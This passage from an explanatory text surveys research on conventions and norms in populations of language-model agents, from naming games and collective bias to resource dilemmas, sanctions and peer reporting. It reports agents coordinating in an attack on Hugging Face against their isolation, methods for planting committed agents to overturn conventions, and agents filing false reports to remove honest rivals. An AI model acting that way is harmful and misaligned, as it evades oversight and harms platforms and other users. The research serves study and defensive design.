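3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If they differ, both lose points.
4. Each agent adds both names and the result to its memory, which holds only its last few meetings.
5. The experimenter draws another pair.

No agent sees what the whole population is doing, and each is rewarded only for its own interactions, not for general agreement.

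Such incentives can still produce a single convention, as an example with four agents shows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), each agent gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch. Suppose four robots with these payoffs have to name a loading area, and two say "dock" while two say "bay". Each robot has one possible partner that uses the same name and two that use the other, so it averages 0 points a meeting. If one robot switched, it would match two of its three partners and average 50.

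If one robot switches from "bay" to "dock", the last "bay" robot loses 50 at every meeting and would get 100 by switching. The "dock" robots average 50 a meeting and would average 0 if they switched. Once the last robot switches, all four get 100 a meeting and none has a reason to change.

The argument also works for larger populations in which any two agents may meet. An agent cannot meet itself, so an agent in a minority, or in an even split, always has more potential partners who use the other name than its own. It has to estimate the split from memory and can make mistakes, but one name eventually dominates everyone's memory. The robots avoid Gilbert's circle because they repeat what has recently worked instead of trying to work out what their partners are thinking.

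### Populations of language models

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli applied the game to language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a population, but the agents still reached conventions that the whole population shared. Sometimes they agreed on words that single agents were unlikely to choose, according to a summary of the experiment in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*. Small groups of agents that always used another word could then overturn the convention.

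In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with twelve models that anyone can download. Each population had 24 copies of one model and a list of ten names, and each copy had a memory of five meetings. Bin Tareaf counted a convention as formed once 95% of the last 50 meetings were matches. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions in most or all of their runs.

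Six models reached a convention within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which this rule can detect one. That looks too fast for trial and error, and the list of names partly explains it. Every agent saw the names in the same order, and the five models with surviving records of the early meetings agreed from the start on the first name listed. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 meetings, or about six to eleven per agent. They still settled on the name they had chosen before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its place on the list. A standard mathematical version of the game, with no language model, needed a median of 2,076 meetings.

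### Whether the models already knew the game

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's results might not show conventions emerging. Agents in the naming game keep the name that last produced a match, so it is trivial that they use it again. The models' training data may also have described such games, in which case the models could be reproducing the known outcome. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the prompt to a language model, it identified a coordination game, advised repeating any successful choice, and predicted rapid agreement.

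Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that agreement within a pair can work against agreement in the population. If two of the four robots kept using "dock" after their first match and the other two kept using "bay", the population would stay divided. Following the models' own advice would therefore have prevented agreement across the population. When the researchers asked the models whether they faced one player or a population, every model answered every time that it faced one player.

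The reply also describes behaviour that a memorised script does not explain. An agent following a script about rapid agreement should keep a convention once it has formed, yet committed minorities overturned conventions. Some populations of Llama 3.1 replaced an established word with another even without committed agents.

These points are strong evidence against a fixed script. A weaker form of the objection remains, that training may have given the models a general habit of copying what they have seen. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents might infer from prior knowledge that repeating a success is sensible, and see no problem in it. The origin of the habit matters little to a designer, since agents in use will have it too, but it does matter for the claim that incentives produced the agreement. Bin Tareaf reports that conventions still formed when agents were rewarded for mismatches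 instead of matches, although agents following the payoffs should have stopped agreeing. Self-interest is enough in theory to create a convention, but language models also converge for other reasons, so their agreement is not evidence that agreeing benefits them.

### How neutral agents reach a biased result

An agent has an individual bias if it favours one name before it has interacted with another agent. A population has a collective bias if interaction makes one name become the convention more often than the agents' first choices would suggest. Collective bias can appear even when the agents have no individual bias.

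Suppose an agent with an empty memory says "dock" or "bay" with equal probability. Suppose also that after a mismatch, when its memory contains one of each, it says "bay" 60% of the time. When two agents with this memory meet, both say "bay" in 36% of cases and both say "dock" in 16%. "Bay" therefore produces more than twice as many matches, and each match makes the agents more likely to say it again. A test of single agents with empty memories would not detect this bias.

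Flint and colleagues measured this effect with four models and two-word games, using word pairs that earlier work had found sensitive to bias, such as "her" and "his". An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories, so they calculated how likely each model was to say each word given each memory. They could then simulate large populations without running the model at each meeting.

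In populations of 24, interaction strengthened some individual biases, created others and reversed a few. All four models had nearly the same first choices between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations tended to agree on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and only populations of at least six agents reversed this preference.

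Larger populations were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. The population size at which every run ended with the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests a few dozen agents may therefore see results vary between runs, even though a large deployment would produce the same result every time.

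### Whose convention wins when models are mixed

Those populations each contained copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, with eight agents of each. Each model had its own label, a meaningless string of five letters, and its agents started with memories filled with that label, so the three groups began in complete disagreement.

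The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families, which included GPT-5, Gemini and a Claude group led by Opus 5. With only two models and twelve agents of each, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of runs in the four families tested. The advantage seems to come from size or capability, because the labels of three similarly sized models from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, close to the 33% expected by chance.

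Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how the models use their memories. An agent that says each label as often as it appears in its memory starts to change what it says as soon as other labels enter. Larger models say the most common label more often than its share of the memory, so they change more slowly, and the smaller models move toward the larger models' labels. The researchers fitted this tendency from the same runs they wanted to explain, and they only conjecture that it arises because larger models make better use of examples in a prompt.

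The prompt mentioned neither a reward nor a goal of agreement, which is further evidence that language models can converge without an incentive. The result also matters for fairness, because if agents from several companies form their own conventions, the company with the strongest model will probably set most of them, even if it never tries to and its conventions are no better than the others.

### How a minority overturns a convention

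Committed agents use one name whatever the others do. Suppose every other agent uses whichever name it heard from most of its last five partners, and all of them start with "dock". If 25% of the population is committed to "bay", about 10% of the ordinary agents will by chance have heard "bay" from at least three of their last five partners. They start saying it too, so the others hear it more often. After each ordinary agent has met five more partners, about 20% of them say "bay". After another five, 32% do, and eventually all of them do. If only 10% of the population is committed, the spread stalls with about 1% of ordinary agents converted. The threshold for converting everyone in this simple model is a committed group of just under 17% of the population.

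Experiments with people have put the threshold between 21% and 25%. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven of the twelve models, and none fell within the human range. Two tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%. Two more models kept their convention even when 40% of the agents were committed against it. In a single run of one model, six committed agents among 24 (25%, within the human range) overturned a convention after 162 meetings, but Bin Tareaf presents this run only as an illustration.

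The range was wider still in the original experiments by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, which found thresholds from 2% to 67% depending on the model, according to Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. One model's threshold is therefore a poor guide to another's.

The threshold also depends on the two conventions involved. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair for which 3% of a population could force a change in one direction, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Attackers can sometimes exploit such differences by moving a population to an intermediate convention and then to the one they want. This seldom reduces the total number of committed agents needed, but a convention that is hard to replace with one alternative may still be easier to replace with another.

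Shymanski and colleagues simulated simple agents that copy the majority around them, alongside committed agents that move from place to place. In many configurations, the committed minority always won if the simulation ran long enough. The agents were not language models, and the ordinary ones stayed in one place, so the result is more a warning that short tests may miss a minority's eventual win than a forecast.

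### Who meets whom

The argument about the four robots rested on the assumption that any two of them might meet. In experiments with people, populations that mixed freely reached one convention, but populations in which each person interacted only with a few fixed neighbours did not. Neighbours can agree among themselves and then have little reason to change, even though most people elsewhere use a different name.

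Passaro and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the same four models and the word probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted. When each agent had only four fixed partners, agreement took up to twelve times as long as in a freely mixing population. The network changed which word the agents agreed on in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair in which every population reached agreement. In one of these, GPT-4o populations of 100,000 always chose "she" when they mixed freely and always chose "he" when each agent had four partners.

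Networks had a larger effect on security. On the most uneven network, a few agents had many partners and most had few. Among 10,000 agents, the median number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was about 1,600 when the researchers placed them at random, about 260 when they placed them in the best-connected positions, and about 3,500 when they placed them in the least-connected ones. An attacker needs only some committed agents in well-connected positions, such as a broker that most buyers and sellers use, and doesn't have to break into or trick any other agent.

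For most of the models, conventions were also harder to overturn in a freely mixing population than on a network, so tests that pair agents at random can make a convention look safer than it is. Llama was a partial exception. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the game has only two words, so the size of these effects may well differ in current systems. However, well-connected positions had an advantage in every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested.

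### Agreement on a poor convention

In the naming game, every name is equally good for the agents, but when some options are better than others, the same process can settle on a worse one. In Hi-Lo, agents that learn from past meetings settle on Low if too few of their early partners pick High. An agent that then tries High alone matches nobody and soon returns to Low, although everyone would be better off if they all chose High.

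Conventions can also be unfair. Suppose two companies' robots share the narrow corridor and learn from early chance meetings that red robots enter and blue robots wait. The blue robots do best to wait, as they would under a written rule, and get 1 each time while the red robots get 2. The convention favours red only because red was ahead at the start. Incentives are enough to keep it in place, but somebody has to use a wider principle to judge whether it is good.

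During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents developed conventions that nobody had planned, outside any designed game. About 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), a study of published accounts of the incident, describes norms that emerged among them. Some messaging conventions arose independently more than once, some agents came to direct others, and some acted for the group to their own detriment. The conventions often held but sometimes broke down into conflict, and some agents refused to take part. The investigators warned that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated. Agents that accepted a loss for their group went beyond narrow self-interest, but this did not protect Hugging Face, which was outside the group.

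### When to write the rule, and what to measure

A designer can reasonably let a convention form when the options are about equally good for everyone, the agents meet often and early failures do little harm. Examples include names, message formats and which side of a wide corridor to keep to. Agents can also adjust such a convention when conditions change, without waiting for developers to negotiate a new version.

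Agents make errors while learning by trial and error, so aircraft on a collision course can't settle on a convention this way. A written rule is also better when the options divide gains unequally or affect outsiders, because repeated interaction does not account for those effects. It is better, too, when agents seldom meet or when somebody would profit from planting committed agents. A developer can combine the two methods by letting agents find a convention in simulation, comparing it with the alternatives, and making it a written rule if it is good enough.

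To find a bad convention, the developer should start many populations from scratch, at the size and with the mix of models planned for real use, and record how often each convention takes hold. Comparing those results with the first choices of single agents reveals collective bias. The developer then has to work out how well the average agent, the worst-off agent and the people outside the group fare under each convention, since the rate of agreement doesn't measure this.

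Developers also need to test separately whether a convention can resist attack. They can add committed agents in growing numbers to the network the agents will actually use, starting with the best-connected positions. They need to test switches to and from each plausible rival convention separately. The tests should also include small changes to the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, presenting the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence cut Phi-3's rate of forming conventions from 90% to zero, while a self-interested persona raised Llama 3.1's rate from zero to 100%. If agreement depends on a prompt's layout, a routine update by one developer could end it for everyone.

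## Getting agents to keep the norm

Agents that have settled on a convention usually keep to it, because any agent that departs from it immediately loses something. A norm that solves a dilemma needs more support. A designer can tell agents about the norm in a prompt, train them to follow it, or penalise those that break it. Whichever method the designer uses, an agent that complies out of self-interest will stop when the payoffs change, while an agent that follows a principle may continue, if training gave it the principle the designer intended.

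### Telling agents what happens if everyone does it

The best-known test of telling is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*. It puts five copies of a language model in charge of a shared stock. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and announces them.
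3. The agents discuss the results freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. Otherwise the game lasts 12 months. Starting from a full lake, the agents can each take 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. Each then catches 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything more.

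Even a narrowly self-interested agent has reason to show some restraint. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The 40 tons left grow to 80, and the five can hold the stock there by taking 8 tons each. The greedy agent then ends the year with 108 tons instead of 120. It profits only if the others help refill the lake. If all five take 6 tons in the second month and 10 from then on, the greedy agent ends with 126 tons and the others with 116. A model whose copies empty the lake in the first month is therefore serving its own interest poorly, probably because it failed to look ahead.

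Most models from 2024 failed in this way. Piatti and colleagues ran five simulations with each model in each of three settings (fishing, grazing and river pollution) that share the same arithmetic. GPT-4o kept the stock alive for the full year in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. No other model in the main comparison did so in any run. Conversation helped the more successful models, which overused the stock by 22% more when they could not talk.

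The researchers then added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, the sustainable maximum. The stock lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units.

Piatti and colleagues call this universalization because the sentence makes an agent consider what happens if everybody acts alike. But the sentence also gives the agent the sustainable limit, so the agent doesn't have to calculate it. An agent that cares only about its own catch could use that number just as well. Other tests by the same researchers suggest that many models needed it. When a model had to choose a catch without discussion, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and the models that were better at working out the limit also kept the stock alive longer.

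A reproduction gives further evidence for this reading. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per set-up. Some of their results were:

| Model | Months survived, without the sentence | With it | Tons caught per agent, without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
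| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |

GPT-4o is the most informative case. Without the sentence, its agents kept the lake's fish from dying out, but only by catching far less than they could have. With the sentence, they caught more. A correct figure for the limit would have that effect, but an appeal to restraint should not. An agent that truly universalized would also settle on 10 tons, but it would need the same figure to do so. To test whether the number or the universalizing explains the change, an experimenter could ask some agents "what if everyone did that?" without giving a number, and give others the number without mentioning everyone.

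The description of the task also affects whether agents cooperate. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a mathematically equivalent task, in which agents sharing a house had to clear rubbish before it made the house unlivable. Eight of eleven models lasted the full year in every run, compared with three of twelve in the fishery. The agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. A developer who tests a norm under one description therefore can't assume that it will hold under another.

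Newcomers can also make a norm harder to keep. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle down before adding a fifth, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and each agent's average catch fell by almost half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then caught less after the others objected.

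Agents can also pass a norm on to weaker models. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one of GPT-4o-mini kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run. The smaller model overfished in the first month and cut back when the others explained the problem. With two copies of the smaller model, only one run in three lasted the year. With three, the stock collapsed after one month every time, because the damage was done before the agents first talked.

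### Training a preference into the model

A prompt can also tell an agent what to value. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Their prompts described the model as purely self-interested in some runs and as balancing self-interest with universalization in others. It cooperated often under both descriptions, and its choices depended little on the payoffs.

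The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it further on new examples to change its numerical weights. They made one version a *homo economicus*, which maximises its own payoff, and another a *homo moralis*, the mixture of egoism and universalization that Alger and Weibull proposed, with *k* set at 1/2. The examples came from calculations instead of human judgments:

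1. Choose four payoffs between 0 and 100 that make a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move.
2. Assume that the other player cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection.
3. Calculate which strategy gives the chosen type of agent the highest utility.
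4. Write out the reasoning and the answer as the reply the model should learn to give.

Each version learned from only 400 examples. In four fifths of them, the chosen type would act differently from other types, such as an altruist.

In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. When *homo economicus* moves first, it expects 47.2 from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. When it moves second and the other player has cooperated, it defects to get 90 instead of 81.

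The second move is different under the moral formula. If both players returned cooperation, each would get 81. If both exploited it, each would average 62, because each would be the victim half the time. When the selfish half of the formula is included, returning cooperation scores 65.3 and exploiting it scores 56.6, so *homo moralis* returns it.

Training changed how often the model returned cooperation. In six games of this kind, the original GPT-4o did so 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The self-interested version never did, and the moral version did 89% of the time. The moral version's main exception was a game in which mutual cooperation yielded only 45, while two players who exploited each other would average 50. It returned cooperation just 32% of the time in that game, which is consistent with the formula and suggests that it had evidently learned more than "always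 cooperate".

But neither version fully learned its principle. In that same game, the self-interested version predicted that about half of its partners would cooperate whatever it did. Given that prediction, cooperating first would earn it about 28 points and defecting about 50, yet it always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training included too many examples where cooperating first was correct.

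The versions departed further from theory in the ultimatum game, which was not part of their training. When the proposer offered 15 points out of 100 and a refusal left both players with 10, the self-interested version always refused and the moral version almost always did. A self-interested player should accept, and so should one who universalizes, because everyone gets 10 if everyone refuses such offers. As proposers, both versions always offered an equal split. This may be an ordinary sense of fairness left over from GPT-4o's earlier training.

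Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars. The self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 88 out of 100 if a coworker was on board, but at 20 if a family member was. The moral version gave about 66 in both cases. The researchers had to tell the models that the questions were hypothetical, because otherwise they often refused to answer.

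The researchers tested the two versions in a simulated market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. They had two copies of the same version set prices for 300 rounds, and repeated this three times with each prompt. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, every version charged more than the competitive price, though the moral version did so by the smallest margin. When the prompt pointed out the benefits of undercutting, the moral version often charged slightly less than 1.47, the self-interested version stayed around that price, and the original GPT-4o remained above it.

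The low prices were good for buyers, but the moral formula recommends higher ones. It has each seller imagine that both charge the same price, and the sellers do better when both charge more. For a single round with *k* at 1/2, it gives a price of about 1.71. The formula ignores the buyers' losses. Something other than universalization between the two sellers must have kept prices low, so a developer can't count on this training to protect outsiders.

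Reinforcement learning is another way to train a preference. The agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring a higher reward, and the designer can add a moral term to that reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi have explored this kind of training for language models, and Lu and colleagues build on their work.

In the file exchange, a designer could reward an agent with the sum of both payoffs. Honesty raises that sum whatever the partner does, so the agent learns to be honest even with cheats, who can then exploit it. The designer could instead penalise the agent only for cheating an honest partner, which makes it much like Bicchieri's norm follower. This agent learns to protect itself, but two such agents can get stuck cheating each other. The summed reward is therefore the better choice if the marketplace keeps cheats out, and otherwise the penalty is better.

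### How large a penalty has to be

Penalties can make it in agents' interest to follow a norm they would otherwise break. As with the marketplace's deposit, the penalty must be larger when detection is less likely. If cheating gains an agent 1 and an inspector detects it with probability 1/4, the penalty must be more than 4. If detection also cancels the gain, the agent keeps its 1 with probability 3/4, and any penalty above 3 is enough.

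The penalty must be larger if the inspector sometimes penalises honest agents by mistake. If this happens one time in twenty, being honest lowers an agent's chance of a penalty from 1/4 to 1/20, a difference of only 1/5. The penalty must then be more than 5 to deter cheating, and each honest agent loses at least 0.25 per exchange on average. If honest agents were penalised as often as cheats, no penalty would deter cheating.

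The calculation also leaves out the resources needed for detecting and punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would use their own resources for this. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, each member also received 20 tokens for sanctions. A member could spend one of these tokens to give another member one token or to take away three.

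If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets only 4.6 of them back, so it gains 15.4 by withholding them. The six other members can deter this by spending one punishment token each, which together remove 18 tokens from the free-rider. If the punishment persuades the free-rider to contribute in the next round, each of the six gains 4.6. Punishing is worthwhile for the group, but each member would rather that someone else supplied the tokens. Enforcement is therefore a second dilemma, in which a narrowly self-interested agent has no reason to punish first.

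The table below compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free-riders | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Close to none by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
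| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini wrote in one explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without sanctions. Lu and colleagues saw the same self-interested tendency in o3-mini and o4-mini, which hardly ever cooperated in their Prisoner's Dilemmas.

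But the claim that reasoning turns models into free-riders is too broad. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept to a fixed contribution of about 10 tokens and seldom or never free-rode. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A more cautious conclusion is that designers should not expect cooperation to improve just because a model reasons better.

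All the models preferred rewards to punishments. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from its target. Rewards are the better choice if everyone already contributes. They may be too weak against an agent determined to free-ride, and groups of copies of one cooperative model don't test this. The experimenters also changed the agents' identifiers every round, so an agent could not build a reputation or keep track of who had cheated it. Reasoning models might contribute more if identifiers stayed the same.

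### Agents that report one another

A platform can have agents report breaches instead of leaving them to punish each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, chatbots competing for users, and a fishery adapted from GovSim. Half of the agents in each population were "bad". The researchers made some of these by fine-tuning a model on poor advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and others by telling the model to win at all costs. Any agent could report any other for breaking the platform's rules.

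At first, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the game. The fine-tuned bad agents used reports to remove honest rivals, although nobody had told or trained them to do so. In the marketing and chatbot settings, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

In the fishery, the same bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Self-interest explains the difference. Overfishing harms the agent that reports it, whereas a marketing agent benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not. A designer can therefore rely more on self-interested reports where a breach hurts the reporting agent. But even in the fishery, agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

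Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make the reports more reliable. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before any agent was removed. This helped in almost every setting, but an agent could keep filing false reports without penalty. The second method also removed any agent whose report failed the check. It worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it punished honest agents for mistakes. In the chatbot setting with fine-tuned bad agents, it did worse than removing agents at random.

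The other two methods track each agent's reputation. An agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

which starts at 2/3. The platform adds up the reputations of the agents that have reported the same target, and checks the target when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check, while an agent known for false reports needs others to back it up.

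An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. The last method prevents this with a penalty that grows with each false report. The first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. The table shows what happens to an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports.

| Valid and false reports | Reputation with equal weights | Reputation with growing penalties |
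|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 of each | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.07 |

With equal weights, the agent's reputation never falls below 0.5, so two such agents can always trigger a check. With growing penalties, it takes ten agents with the reputation in the last row to trigger one.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each method on how well it removed bad agents without removing good ones, with 1 as the score for removing agents at random. They tested 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Growing penalties scored between 1.8 and 4.5, and came first or second in 11 of the 12. Removing agents for failed reports scored between 0.7 and 6.8. A platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face is probably better off with growing penalties, though one under known attack might prefer the harsher method.

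The methods also differ in who bears the burden of enforcement. In the public goods game, the agents that punish give up some of their own payoff. Here the platform runs the checks, and honest agents bear some of the burden when it removes them by mistake. The growing penalties needed less checking than the simplest method in 8 of the 12 combinations. These burdens could be greater in practice, because the experiments did not include agents that try to fool the checking model.

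### Learning a norm from what others do

A newcomer may break a norm out of ignorance. In Oldenburg and Tan (2024), *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, agents learn the norms by watching others. Each agent assumes that the others share some set of norms, and when they seem to act against their own interest, it treats this as evidence of what those norms are.

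Suppose a robot sees others walk past ripe apples on a neighbour's land. It starts with a 10% probability that there is a rule, "don't take apples from another agent's land". If there is such a rule, the robot expects agents to pass the apples by 95% of the time. If not, it expects them to do so 30% of the time, perhaps because they have other things to do. Seeing this once raises the robot's probability for the rule to 26%, seeing it twice raises it to 53%, and seeing it three times raises it to 78%. If the robot then sees an agent take an apple, the probability falls to 20%.

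Oldenburg and Tan tested their method in a simulated world with apples, marked territories and a river that agents had to keep clean. The rules included bans, such as not taking apples from foreign territory, and duties, such as cleaning the river within a set time or paying the agent that cleans it. Newcomers learned these rules with far less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. The rules also persisted as new agents gradually replaced experienced ones, and groups that began with different beliefs could settle on shared rules.

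The method lets agents learn what a norm requires, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to comply. Oldenburg and Tan supply one by subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward when it breaks a rule it believes in. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too small, an agent that has learned the rule perfectly will still break it whenever doing so increases its reward.

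### How enforcement can entrench a bad norm

The penalty calculation also applies to a bad norm, such as the rule that A always sends the genuine file and B never does. A gains 1 by breaking this rule, so with the same chance of detection, a penalty of more than 4 makes A comply, even though the rule leaves it below its participation floor.

Agents that learn from observation can then spread such a rule. A newcomer that sees A repeatedly accept a loss has strong evidence that a norm exists, because A is acting against its own interest, but no evidence that the norm is fair or that A complies only from fear of the penalty. Reporting can make things worse if the platform's rules are bad, because a well-designed reputation system is more accurate at removing the agents that break them.

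A designer can reduce this risk by checking whether a norm meets the participation floor and how it affects outsiders before enforcing it. It also helps to give agents a way to contest a rule without breaking it. Otherwise, an agent that refuses to follow a harmful rule looks the same in the records as one that wants to cheat.

### Checking whether agents respond to incentives

Penalties work only if agents notice that payoffs have changed. Bin Tareaf's benchmark of August 2026 includes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs altered so that cooperating is better for an agent whatever its partner does. An agent that still defects in this version lowers its own payoff. It may be repeating what it learned from text about the usual game, in which case a fine for defecting might not change its behaviour either.

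The benchmark's bargaining test gives a reason not to take such responses for granted. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a player who refused an offer received 40 points. A player should then refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold correctly. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction and three never had a clear threshold. In another test, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, although the payoffs stayed the same.

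The only model that got the threshold right was also the only reasoning model in the set. This result and the free-riding of o1-mini and o1-preview suggest that reasoning models may follow incentives more closely. If so, well-designed penalties should work better on them, but they would cooperate less reliably when unprompted. One model is weak evidence for this, and all twelve in the set were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

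On the web, self-interest regularly conflicts with a voluntary norm. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs, or crawlers, should not collect, but the file does not block crawlers. A company that ignores it gets more text for training its models or answering its users' questions, while the site's owner pays for the extra traffic and may lose visitors.

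The owner can check compliance by comparing the site's access records with the file. A crawler that collects a forbidden page under its own name is easy to identify, but one that pretends to be a person's browser is not, so rates based only on declared names probably overstate compliance. The owner can catch some disguised crawlers by setting up a page that the file tells crawlers to avoid and that people never see.

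Blocking the crawler is the obvious penalty, but it works only if the company would lose more without future access than it gained by breaking the norm. A crawler that can return under another name or address loses very little. Site owners would need a reliable way to identify a crawler's operator before the threat could have much effect. They would also need to agree with developers on what the norm covers, for instance whether it applies to an agent that opens a single page because its user asked for it.

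## Setting norms for groups of humans and machines

Suppose a nurse steps into the narrow corridor while two robots are working out which of them goes first. She can't receive their broadcasts, has no serial number and has never seen their specification, but she knows that people in corridors do things like stand aside for someone with a heavy tray. A designer who expects people in the corridor can make the machines follow the norms people already have, let the machines keep their own norms and leave people to work around them, or have people and machines adopt new norms together.

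Human norms suit places with many visitors, because visitors already know them. But most are unwritten, and some are unfair. Machine norms can use abilities that people lack, such as reading another agent's code or reacting within a second. They work well in a closed warehouse, but where people are present, the people have to adapt to norms they had no part in making. New shared norms can give people and machines the tasks each does best, but somebody has to write, teach and revise them.

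In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) argue for the shared option. They ask whether the whole system of people, organisations and machines is ethical, rather than whether a single machine is. In their example of driverless vehicles, owners, passengers, manufacturers, regulators and the public agree on norms. An owner may not use a car without a certificate of roadworthiness, and the manufacturer must install a device that safely disables a car driven for more than an hour without one. The owner may override the device by declaring an emergency. The parties then revise the norms in light of what happens.

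Chopra and Singh also separate accountability from penalties. In another of their examples, a nurse called Don may not give a controlled drug without a prescription, but does so because the patient is dying. If the norm only imposed a penalty, Don could accept it without explaining himself, whereas accountability requires him to explain and may earn him praise. This approach suits a hospital or a city, where someone can bring the parties together. Strangers who meet once on a pavement can rely only on norms they already have.

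### What a machine needs in order to follow human norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, start from a definition of norms close to Bicchieri's. From it, they work out what an agent has to do to represent and apply norms:

- **Tell types of norm apart.** A requirement gives the agent a goal, a prohibition stops it from pursuing one, and a permission lets it carry on.
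- **Recognise the context.** When Malle and colleagues asked people what they should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene.
- **Estimate the norm's strength.** People distinguish what they frown upon from what they forbid. One proposed scale runs from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). The agent also has to estimate how many people comply.
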